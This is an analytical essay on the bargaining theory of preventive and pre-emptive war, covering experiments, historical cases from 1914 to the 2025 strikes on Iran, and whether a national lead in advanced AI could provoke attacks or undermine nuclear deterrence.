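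The $100 example shows how large the advantage has to be. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either player. Each needs at least $55 to be willing to leave the other alone, which would take $110. If the first attacker's chance is only 60 per cent, each needs $40, and any split between $40 and $60 is stable. In general, no stable deal exists if:

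chance of winning when striking first − chance when struck first > the two sides' costs of war added together

Here both costs are shares of the stake. With the 75 per cent advantage, the left side is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.4. Both players would still be better off splitting the money evenly, but neither could rely on the other to keep to the split.

Powell explains pre-emptive war by the same mechanism as preventive war. If a state negotiates instead of attacking, its rival can strike first, and the state's chance of winning may drop, for example, from 75 to 25 per cent. This is a large and very fast shift in power, even though neither side has gained any weapons. The rival would have to compensate the state for giving up the first strike, but cannot credibly promise enough.

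Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. If they did, leaders would want to attack regardless of what diplomats agreed, and he does not find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914. European governments had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle. The peace before 1914 is less reassuring when a weapon is new, because governments have no record of living peacefully with it.

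Most of these models treat war as a single lottery that settles everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev, in *The Armed Peace*, object that this does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles in which the sides can settle before the end. Since both sides want to stop as soon as possible, neither can credibly threaten a long fight in response to a surprise attack. An attacker can therefore expect a shorter and less destructive war, which makes a surprise attack more tempting.

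### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Fearon's gunslingers both want to shoot first. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, considered a milder case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. An armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

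A new weapon could make a government more willing to strike first even if it still prefers peace. Suppose the government values peace at 10, a successful first strike at 6, a war in which both sides attack at once at 3, and being struck first at 0. It will attack only if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to attack is above 57 per cent. If a new weapon raises the value of a successful first strike from 6 to 9, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. If the rival has the same weapon, its threshold falls too, which gives each government more reason to suspect the other.

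Fearon doubts that this would lead two rational governments to war. If both prefer peace, they should be able to say so and believe each other, since neither would gain from deceiving the other. He also cites Powell's 1989 argument that no such spiral of fear exists between rational adversaries.

Reciprocal fear, the danger Schelling described, therefore seems to need another condition to lead to war, such as false alarms or too little time to talk. Rapid change could plausibly bring both, because officers would have little experience of new warning systems and leaders would have less time to check their warnings. This makes reciprocal fear more relevant to a crisis that lasts minutes than to one that lasts weeks.

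### Bargaining over power itself

In Fearon's basic model, governments bargain over what is in dispute but not over the weapons that determine who would win it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength to avoid an attack. The state cannot credibly promise to behave well later, but dismantling its missiles or withdrawing its troops now would make it less able to make demands.

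Chadefaux adds this option to a two-period model. In each period, one state proposes a division of both the territory and the resources that determine each side's chance of victory. He proves that war never happens in this model, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. In the earlier worked example, the rising state would have to limit its future chance of winning to about 0.478 instead of letting it reach 0.6. It would still be stronger than before and would avoid a war at its weakest moment.

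This seriously challenges the claim that speed itself causes war. If Chadefaux is right, a fast shift is dangerous only when something prevents governments from limiting it. States sometimes negotiate about power directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

But Chadefaux also shows that such deals can be too costly or impossible. He names three obstacles:

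- **Third parties.** A state that disarms to reassure one rival may become vulnerable to another.
- **Domestic politics.** A leader who gives away military strength may lose office for it.
- **Fungibility.** States may be unable to exchange one kind of resource for another, so a rising state may have nothing suitable to give up.

His proof also assumes that states can transfer power in amounts as small as they like, but some sources of power come in large pieces. Control of a mountain pass, for example, might sharply improve a state's chance of victory, while the land just short of it makes little difference. In a related model, Powell finds that bargaining can break down at such a point. If war destroys 20 per cent of the stake's value, patient states are certain to fight only if the chance of winning jumps by at least 0.25. A technology that gives little advantage until it works, and a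 large one afterwards, could cause the same problem.

Arms-control agreements take time to negotiate and check, and a fast shift in power may finish first, leaving governments nothing to bargain over. Governments in Chadefaux's model agree instantly, so his result may be too optimistic about very rapid shifts.

### When the rival arms in secret

Many power shifts happen because a government decides to invest in weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), include that decision in their model, and war does not follow in two cases. If a rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, arming is pointless, so the government does not try. If the resulting shift would be too small to justify an attack, the government arms and its rival tolerates it.

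War becomes possible when governments can arm in secret. If they never did so, rivals would have no reason to attack, which would make secret arming safe. If they always armed in secret, rivals would attack whenever they expected a large enough shift in power. Between these extremes, governments sometimes arm and rivals sometimes attack, with neither sure what the other will do.

Preventive attacks can hit a state that was not arming. Suppose an attack would lose a government three periods' worth of the stake, and letting a rival finish a secret weapon would lose it ten. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is building the weapon is above 30 per cent. A government that correctly puts the chance at 40 per cent will therefore attack, and on average six in ten such attacks will hit a state with no weapons programme.

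Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes how Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Iraq had a nuclear programme. Iraq's denials did not settle the matter, because a government with a secret programme would also deny having one.

When a shift in power results from a government's decision to arm, Debs and Monteiro's result implies that secrecy matters as much as speed. Inspections that reliably reveal an investment in arms should prevent both the arming and the attack meant to stop it. Speed still matters because a faster programme gives inspectors less time to find it before it succeeds.

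Their result applies less well when power grows as a by-product of something a state would do anyway, such as expanding its economy. The state may then be unwilling to stop even under threat, so Fearon's original commitment problem arises again, even without secrecy. A technology with both civilian and military uses could create both dangers, because a government would have good economic reasons to keep developing it and its rivals could not easily tell how much of the work was military.

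## How the theory of preventive war stands up to evidence

Bargaining models show that a fast shift in power can make war rational, but governments may not reason as the models assume. Researchers have tested the idea on students and members of the public, and against two centuries of data. Records also show what leaders said when they were deciding whether to attack a rising rival.

### Students in the role of rival states

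In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) recruited students in Nanjing, China, to play a simple bargaining game for money. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player a share of ten tokens, and the declining player either accepted or fought. A fight ended the game. The winner took all 20 tokens, and each player paid five for fighting.

In the main version, the declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could offer at most ten tokens in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so a declining player who cared only about average winnings should always have fought in the first.

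Abbink and colleagues then removed the problem in two ways. One version cut the declining player's initial chance of winning to 70 per cent, which made an early fight worth only nine tokens. Another kept that chance at 80 per cent but made the rising player's promise about the second stage binding.

| Version | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls from 80 to 30 per cent | Always fight | 56.6% |
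| Chance of winning falls from 70 to 30 per cent | Never fight | 41.0% |
| 80 to 30 per cent, with binding promises | Never fight | 44.3% |

The 230 students each played one version for 20 rounds, with randomly chosen partners. The differences from the main version, about 16 and 12 percentage points, were too large to attribute to chance but far smaller than the theory predicts. Abbink and colleagues had chosen a demanding test, because the value of an early fight differed by only two tokens between the first two versions.

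Some fights happened because rising players offered too little. Even when their promises were binding, they offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 per cent of cases, and declining players then fought about 60 per cent of the time. When the offer was high enough, declining players still fought 32 per cent of the time. In the main version, however, many players kept the peace when they should have attacked, perhaps because they preferred a sure ten tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average.

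Non-binding promises had no measurable effect. Players were right to ignore them, because the rising players who reached the second stage of the main version offered an average of only half a token. Letting players exchange messages before each round reduced the number of wars, as did keeping the same pairs throughout. When fighting cost nine tokens instead of five, players almost never fought if the rising player made the largest possible first offer.

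The political scientist Kai Quek also found that a commitment problem sharply increased conflict in separate laboratory games. The mechanism therefore affects real behaviour, but talk, repeated dealings and high costs can weaken it.

### Citizens facing a rising power

In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley tested the theory on 1,372 members of the American public, recruited online in late 2013 and early 2014. He asked them to imagine an island that the United States shared with another country. The other country wanted a small part of the American territory, and respondents could accept the demand or reject it and start a conflict. Some read that the other country would become slightly more powerful, others that it would become much more powerful. Some also read that both governments would publicly agree to the new division.

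People were significantly more likely to choose conflict when they expected a large shift in power and there was no public agreement. A public agreement removed the effect of the large shift. Promises did not help in the Nanjing study, where students dealt with anonymous partners and soon learned that promises were worthless. Tingley's respondents, by contrast, may have assumed that a government would face consequences for breaking its word in public.

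In a second experiment, another 1,388 people imagined that the United States had been the weaker side when the two countries divided the territory and had since grown stronger. Most did not want to take more land. Tingley found some support for doing so only after adding a line saying that many Americans disliked the existing division. This result is a problem for the standard models, which assume that a rising state will use its new strength. But the danger of preventive war remains, because a declining state cannot know what its rival's citizens want, and people seem to find another country's rise more threatening than their own.

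Respondents also explained their choices in their own words. The most common reason in the first experiment was that the United States should act while it was still stronger, which is the logic of preventive war. Others wrote about the expense and loss of life, or wanted to negotiate or sell the island. A larger shift made respondents less likely to raise these concerns and more likely to favour acting early.

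Tingley defends the use of ordinary citizens on the grounds that leaders come from the same population, vary in similar ways and pay attention to public opinion. The two studies are reasonable evidence that the preventive motive comes naturally to people, but weaker evidence of how often a government would act on it. The students in Nanjing earned about $10 each, and no lives were at stake in either study. Presidents and prime ministers have intelligence reports, military advice and years of experience with the same rivals, and they may lose cities if they are wrong. Fighting nearly disappeared in the laboratory when it became expensive, which suggests that these stakes matter. However, Levy cites psychological evidence that people accept more risk when they face losses, and that political leaders tend to take excessive risks to keep what they have.

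### Two centuries of data

The theory is hard to test statistically because leaders act on the power they expect their rivals to have, whereas historians can measure only the power those rivals turned out to have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to predict states' future power and used its predictions as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. Within a pair of states, when one state's expected future chance of winning a war went up, the other became more likely to start one.

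This supports the theory's prediction that shifts in power make war more likely. But war between any two states in a given year is rare, so it could remain unlikely even if the risk rose sharply. If the normal chance were one in 1,000, for example, a shift in power that doubled it would still leave an average of 998 years in every 1,000 without war.

*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online course, offers rough evidence that expected shifts in power can have very little effect on conflict. Its data cover pairs of neighbouring states, and pairs that include a major power, from 1816 to 2010. Each state has an index of capability, and the size of a shift is one minus the factor by which the ratio between the two indices changes from one year to the next. If two states begin level and one state's index then grows by 20 per cent, the shift is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.17. The average shift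 was about 0.08. Military disputes were more common when a larger shift followed the next year. This relationship was statistically significant but negligible in practice.

That exercise is for teaching and includes disputes well short of war. It also measures the actual shift in power over the next year, whereas Bell and Johnson estimated the shift leaders would have expected. It therefore doesn't refute them, but it is a reason not to treat ordinary changes in power as a major cause of conflict.

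Sudden changes are harder to study this way. The standard index counts such things as soldiers, population and steel production. Levy points out that it does not capture Iraq's nuclear programme or the Trans-Siberian Railway, which Japan feared in 1904 because it would help Russia move forces to East Asia. The theory treats such abrupt jumps in military strength as the most dangerous, so statistics may understate their effect.

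*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* models states that can borrow, and predicts that costly credit makes war more likely because a rising state that cannot borrow cheaply has less to offer its rival now. Data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 support that prediction. The model also implies that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous, a description that fits a technological breakthrough better than steady economic growth.

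### Germany and Russian rearmament in 1914

German leaders before the First World War closely resembled the leaders in the models. Russia was enlarging its army and modernising its railways, and expected to finish by 1917. According to Levy, German commanders were confident that they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that after 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and its ally France together.

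Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, later recalled a conversation in the spring of 1914 with Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff. Moltke thought Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years, and urged a preventive war while Germany could still win. Jagow said he refused. In July, after the assassination in Sarajevo, he wrote to the German ambassador in London that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany must not shrink from a fight if one came.

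Jagow's letter shows why the war is hard to classify. Fear of Russia made German leaders more willing to take risks, but it had not made them attack in the spring. They also wanted to support Austria-Hungary, their only dependable ally, and some hoped that Russia would stay out. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer put more weight on Germany's own ambitions for power in Europe. The preventive motive probably helps to explain why a crisis in the Balkans became a general war, and why Germany did less than it could have to stop that happening, but it does not explain the crisis itself.

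Germany was also growing in power relative to Britain. A state can gain on one rival while falling behind another, which complicates any explanation in which a declining state attacks a rising one.

### American restraint from 1945 to 1964

The early nuclear period is a hard test for the theory because the United States had a large lead, expected to lose it, and did not attack.

Some Americans, including John von Neumann, favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet bomb test, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested that the United States might start a war to secure peace. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites within a week if ordered. President Truman then said in a broadcast to the country that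 Americans did not believe in preventive war.

NSC-68, the government's main review of policy toward the Soviet Union that year, had already rejected the idea. It held that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable, and that nuclear strikes alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet troops could then overrun much of Europe. The second objection was even stronger in 1947, when the United States had only about a dozen bombs. By the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had some too.

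President Eisenhower had earlier worried about the cost of permanent deterrence, but he dismissed preventive war at a press conference in August 1954. The official policy adopted the following winter ruled it out.

China was an easier target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb a month later. State Department analysts had argued that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the military balance.

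These refusals partly fit the formal models, in which a declining state should hold back if war would do it too much harm or if the shift in power is too small to matter. But moral objections and domestic politics also played a part, and most of the models leave them out. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought Americans would support bold military action only after great anger or great fright, and that politicians seldom risk everything for a speculative long-term gain. Leaders who face elections have to answer for a war themselves, but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors.

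### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

Israel has been more willing to use force against nuclear programmes. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and that Israel had to strike before the reactor began operating because a later attack could spread radioactive material over the city. The reactor's start-up therefore set a deadline for the attack, which is a more specific pressure than a general fear of decline.

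Critics noted that Begin faced an election three weeks later. The raid may not have delayed Iraq for long, because Iraq moved its efforts into a secret uranium enrichment programme. Historians still dispute whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to have one. Levy lists a rival's ability to rebuild among the calculations for any preventive strike. If the rival can rebuild within a few years, the attacker may gain little and still risk retaliation.

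In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, later concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request to bomb it, partly because American intelligence had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. The two allies had access to much of the same evidence but made different decisions. Israel was closer to Syria and had more to fear. Some analysts think Israel also wanted to restore its military reputation after an unsuccessful war in Lebanon the year before.

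Israel stayed officially silent about the raid for more than ten years, which helped Syria's president avoid pressure to retaliate. A limited strike need not lead to a wider war if the target is weak and both sides prefer to say little.

### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025

The Bush administration justified invading Iraq as pre-emption. In October 2002 the president warned that the United States could not wait for proof that might arrive as a "mushroom cloud". Iraq was not about to attack, so Political Violence at a Glance rightly classes the invasion as preventive. American inspectors later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

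Some explanations of the invasion of Iraq give weapons a smaller role. Officials also hoped to replace a hostile dictator with a friendly democracy, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they had more public support for using force. Levy describes the popular fear of an Iraqi bomb as the main justification American leaders used, which leaves open how much that fear motivated the leaders themselves.

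Debs and Monteiro's theory of secret arming predicts mistakes of this kind. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, a summary of their argument, adds that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target states that are not arming. In the earlier example, a government attacked if it put the chance of a secret programme above 30 per cent. If better weapons cut the losses it expects from attacking by two-thirds, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Nine in ten attacks launched at that threshold would hit a state with no programme.

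Iran did have an advanced nuclear programme, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the level used in weapons. Israel began bombing nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites nine days later. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build a bomb within months, but in March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one. By both accounts Iran did not yet have a bomb, so the Israeli attack was preventive, although Israeli officials called it pre-emptive.

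The timing also suggests that Israel acted on an opportunity. It had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and Syria's pro-Iranian government had fallen that December. Attacking in June 2025 was therefore less risky than it would have been two years earlier, and possibly less risky than it would be later if Iran rebuilt its defences.

The fighting stopped after 12 days. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The strikes destroyed much equipment but made the remaining programme harder to monitor. In Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden work is a cause of further attacks.

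*Nuclear Opportunism* argues that nuclear-armed patrons limited the escalation of the conflicts of 2025. It says the balance between the United States, NATO and Russia kept the wars in Iran and Ukraine from becoming global but still allowed brutal conventional fighting. This fits Ukraine better than Iran, which received little military help from Russia that June.

### Why most rising states escaped attack

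Nine states have built nuclear weapons since the United States did: the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. No government bombed any of their programmes before they had a weapon. Since 1945 states have bombed the nuclear facilities of only three countries, Iraq, Syria and Iran, some of them more than once. Many other countries began nuclear research with possible military uses and gave it up without being attacked.

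Rivals considered attacking several of the nine nuclear-armed states. In 1969, Soviet officials sounded out the United States about a strike on China. In 1994, the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's main reactor, but it expected bombing to start a war that could devastate Seoul and reached a deal instead. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The three countries that were bombed were much weaker than their attackers. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides begin further apart in power. Schub explains that this is partly because a smaller shift is then enough to make bargaining fail. Fearon's formula gives the same result. With the values used earlier, the largest safe rise in one period is about eight percentage points for a country with a 40 per cent chance of winning, but only about four for one with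 a 10 per cent chance. An attacker also usually loses less by striking a weak target.

A weak state that suddenly gains a powerful technology may therefore be in more danger than a strong one that does. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a major exception, because the declining side was the weaker one. Japanese leaders feared that American trade restrictions would soon leave them without the resources to fight.

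Outside the nuclear cases, it is harder to count how often states attacked and how often they declined to. Abbink and colleagues cite Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, who found that 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. That is not the share of all power shifts that lead to preventive war, because Allison studied dramatic rivalries between leading states, and either side may start a war for reasons that have little to do with decline.

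The refusals also show how much a government's expectations matter. Britain accepted the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century without a war. In 1936, when Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, Britain and France decided not to fight. According to two explanations Levy reports, British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and they feared that even a successful attack would produce an unstable peace that few people considered legitimate. Restraint can also be a mistake, since Britain and France had to fight a much stronger Germany three years later.

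Israel had much less hope of accommodation in 1956. It had failed to buy weapons to match the ones Egypt was getting from Czechoslovakia, and its leaders thought another war was inevitable. Levy considers the preventive motive necessary to explain Israel's attack that autumn, but not sufficient.

Levy had already proposed in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that the motive depends partly on how fast a state expects to decline. His later work gives two reasons why speed might matter. Leaders who do not know how far a rival will rise may take a rapid rise as a sign that it will go a long way. A rapid rise also leaves them less time to find allies, build weapons or reach an agreement. In this account, much of the danger of speed is that it removes the alternatives to war. Britain's slow and peaceful adjustment to American power is consistent with this, but one peaceful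 case cannot establish it, and Levy says only that speed "might also be important".

### Hopes of a quick victory

New technology can also cause war by making an attacker too confident. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that aggressors often have a theory of rapid and fairly easy victory, based partly on new technology. His examples include:

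- **Germany in 1914**, which trusted its railways and industry to defeat France quickly before it turned on Russia.
- **Germany in 1941**, which invaded the Soviet Union without winter coats for its troops after its fast victory over France.
- **The United States in Vietnam**, which relied on helicopters and bombing.
- **The United States in Iraq in 2003**, which expected precision weapons to bring an easy success.
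- **Russia in 2022**, which may have hoped to repeat its almost bloodless seizure of Crimea.

A state can start a war opportunistically, without fearing decline. Suppose that it holds half of a disputed territory and has a 60 per cent chance of conquering all of it, in a war that would bring losses equal to 20 per cent of the territory's value. War is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to that state, less than the 0.5 it already holds, so it does better to keep its half. If a new weapon persuades its leaders that they have an 80 per cent chance and would lose only 10 per cent, they will value war at 0.7 and attack, even if they expect the balance of power to stay the same.

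Lindley and Schildkraut draw the same distinction, classing preventive war among the rational causes of war and optimistic miscalculation among the errors. The two causes need different remedies. A promise of future restraint would reassure a government that fears decline, if it could believe the promise. It would not deter a government that expects an easy conquest, which needs to be convinced that the war will be long and costly.

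Fear of a rival's growing power and the prospect of an easy victory often appear together as motives for war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growth and also had a plan for a quick victory. American leaders in 2003 feared an Iraqi bomb and expected to overthrow Saddam Hussein easily. A government that wants to stop a rival's rise has a strong reason to look for a weapon that promises to do so easily, and may overestimate it. The clearest way to separate the motives is to look at what leaders expected if they did nothing. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 because they thought waiting would be worse, even though they seriously doubted they could defeat the United States. Those doubts would have deterred a government motivated only by the prospect of an easy victory.

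O'Hanlon's list shows that false hopes are common among aggressors whose wars went badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often new weapons lead to war because it omits the many cases in which a state acquired one and did not attack. He accepts that quick victories sometimes happen. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and Israel won its 1967 war in six days. These successes may contribute to false hopes by giving later attackers a precedent.

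### The rarity of true pre-emption

The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even these are debatable. In 1914, by Levy's account, German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that it would take the blame. A government whose main fear was being struck first would not have waited. Chinese leaders in 1950 worried about American troops approaching their border, but also about the long-term threat of a hostile, united Korea next door, which is a preventive concern.

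Attackers have a reason to claim that they are pre-empting, because many people accept a right to strike an enemy who is about to attack, but far fewer would extend it to an enemy who might become dangerous in ten years. Nazi Germany described its 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union as a response to an imminent Soviet attack, a claim that most historians reject.

The same concern for legitimacy can stop a government from pre-empting even when it has good warning. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack later that day. The army's chief of staff asked to bomb Syria first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because Israel would need American help and might not get it if seen as the aggressor. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. American weapons began arriving by air about a week after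 the fighting started.

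## Would a lead in advanced AI provoke an attack?

Countries that had their nuclear programmes bombed by other states, such as Iraq and Syria, were too weak to hit back hard. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other's AI programme would be far more dangerous than those raids. This gives leaders on both sides a strong reason not to order one. Some writers think an attack could happen anyway, because AI might remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide.

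Bostrom calls the underlying danger a *type-2a vulnerability*, in which a technology gives powerful actors both the ability and an incentive to devastate civilisation. His example is the "safe first strike", an attack that destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. In the Cold War, each superpower had enough well-hidden weapons, many of them in submarines, to retaliate after any attack. If submarines had been easy to find, each side would have had a reason to strike first, and to fear that the other would.

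AI could create this danger in two ways. A state far ahead in AI might become able to strike first safely, and do so. A rival that expected this might attack early, while its own weapons could still deter retaliation.

### What an early attack requires

A lead in AI would provoke a preventive attack only if several things were true together:

1. Advanced AI can give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage.
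2. The rival's leaders believe this.
3. They can tell that the other side is getting close.
4. An attack would stop the programme, or delay it long enough to matter.
5. The attacker could bear the retaliation.

If each of the five premises had an even chance of being true and they were unrelated, all five would hold only about 3 per cent of the time. Strictly, though, the first premise need not be true, as long as leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses the difference between what AI can do and what leaders think it can do. His contribution appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned.

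Burdette and Demelash, also at RAND, analyse the question most directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The list above omits the last variable, which matters because a government that trusts its rival has little reason to attack, however fast the rival is rising.

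They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. According to a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the finding about growth and military advantages in his newsletter (Clark (2025), *Import AI 430*).

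Suppose leaders think that domination by a rival would be as bad as nuclear war. They would then see an attack as worthwhile if it reduced the risk of domination by more than it raised the risk of nuclear war.

| Leaders' estimate that the rival will come to dominate | Chance that the attack prevents it | Largest added risk of nuclear war worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
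| 50% | 10% | 5% |

Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction would risk almost nothing to stop it, but those who take it seriously might approve an operation with only a 10 per cent chance of success, provided it was unlikely to start a war. Covert sabotage is therefore more plausible than bombing. Burdette and Demelash report a low probability of war specifically, whereas Mueller counts sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations as preventive attacks.

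### How decisive a lead could be

According to Mueller, believers in AGI expect it to give a state weapons and cyber capabilities that nobody can defend against, a defence against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the power to manipulate an adversary's politics. A state with all four could probably dominate other states, but one that only grew richer and built better drones might not.

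*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) claims that anyone who thinks the United States must race to develop advanced AI because the winner will dominate should also expect the race to provoke an attack. According to the paper, AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence and improved the state's forces very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement by developing their own systems. The paper takes no position on whether superintelligence would meet these conditions.

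A lead would also have to last. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that leading companies are far from being able to stop capable states from stealing their models. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power. Even without theft, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A lead of months would give a state little military advantage at the current pace of progress, but might be enough if AI had begun to improve itself very quickly.

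In an essay for the same collection, Fearon applies the slow-adoption objection to weapons. Since countries still have to manufacture new weapons and train forces to use them, he suspects the greatest military benefits of AGI may go to whichever country can use it to reform its arms industry. Such reform would take years and would depend on politics and organisation as much as on who had AGI first.

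### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon mainly argues that AGI is very unlikely to make a nuclear-armed state safe to attack. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its wealth, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. Economic growth and better conventional weapons would help a state much less in such a crisis than in a war of the earlier kind.

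AGI could end this protection only if it made possible a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear weapons. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. If a country had 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A single surviving weapon could destroy a city, and even with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, there would be nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survived.

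This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently, but a single cyberattack on the enemy's command system might disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that states already keep these systems largely separate from other networks and could separate them further. Any loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

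He adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack. A computer that manages air traffic can learn from millions of flights, but a disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to deceive the computer planning it. An AI could run simulations, but the attacker would have no good way to check whether they were right. The defender could add decoys, move weapons at random or send submarines to large lakes where enemy hunters could not follow. A missile shield would face similar problems. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

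Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, though he thinks a country facing such an AI would have even bigger problems. He also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital. His argument is about conquest and disarming strikes.

Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since it would be so far beyond human abilities. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and they cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not identify a way to defeat a well-hidden nuclear force, and Fearon gives specific reasons why finding one would be difficult.

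Fearon thinks the larger difficulty is that an attacker should be almost certain a disarming strike would work, whereas a government that fears such a strike may panic if it thinks the chance is 10 per cent. AI could therefore make a government fear for its nuclear weapons without making them safe to attack. A frightened government would still have better options than war, such as adding submarines and decoys, if it had time to build them. Fearon accepts that the resulting arms race would also be dangerous. He thinks leaders would be unlikely to plan a first strike in cold blood, and worries more that in an intense crisis each side might come to fear a first strike by the other.

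### What leaders believe and what they can see

Most leaders do not yet seem to act as if the winner of an AI race will dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, and see little public sign that China is racing to build it. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The US government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected the winner to gain permanent dominance.

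China's leaders may also have reasons to let the United States go first. Mueller suggests that they might prefer to follow closely, steal what they can and apply the technology better. An attack would make little sense under this strategy, because it would destroy the research that Chinese spies hoped to collect. China's leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company.

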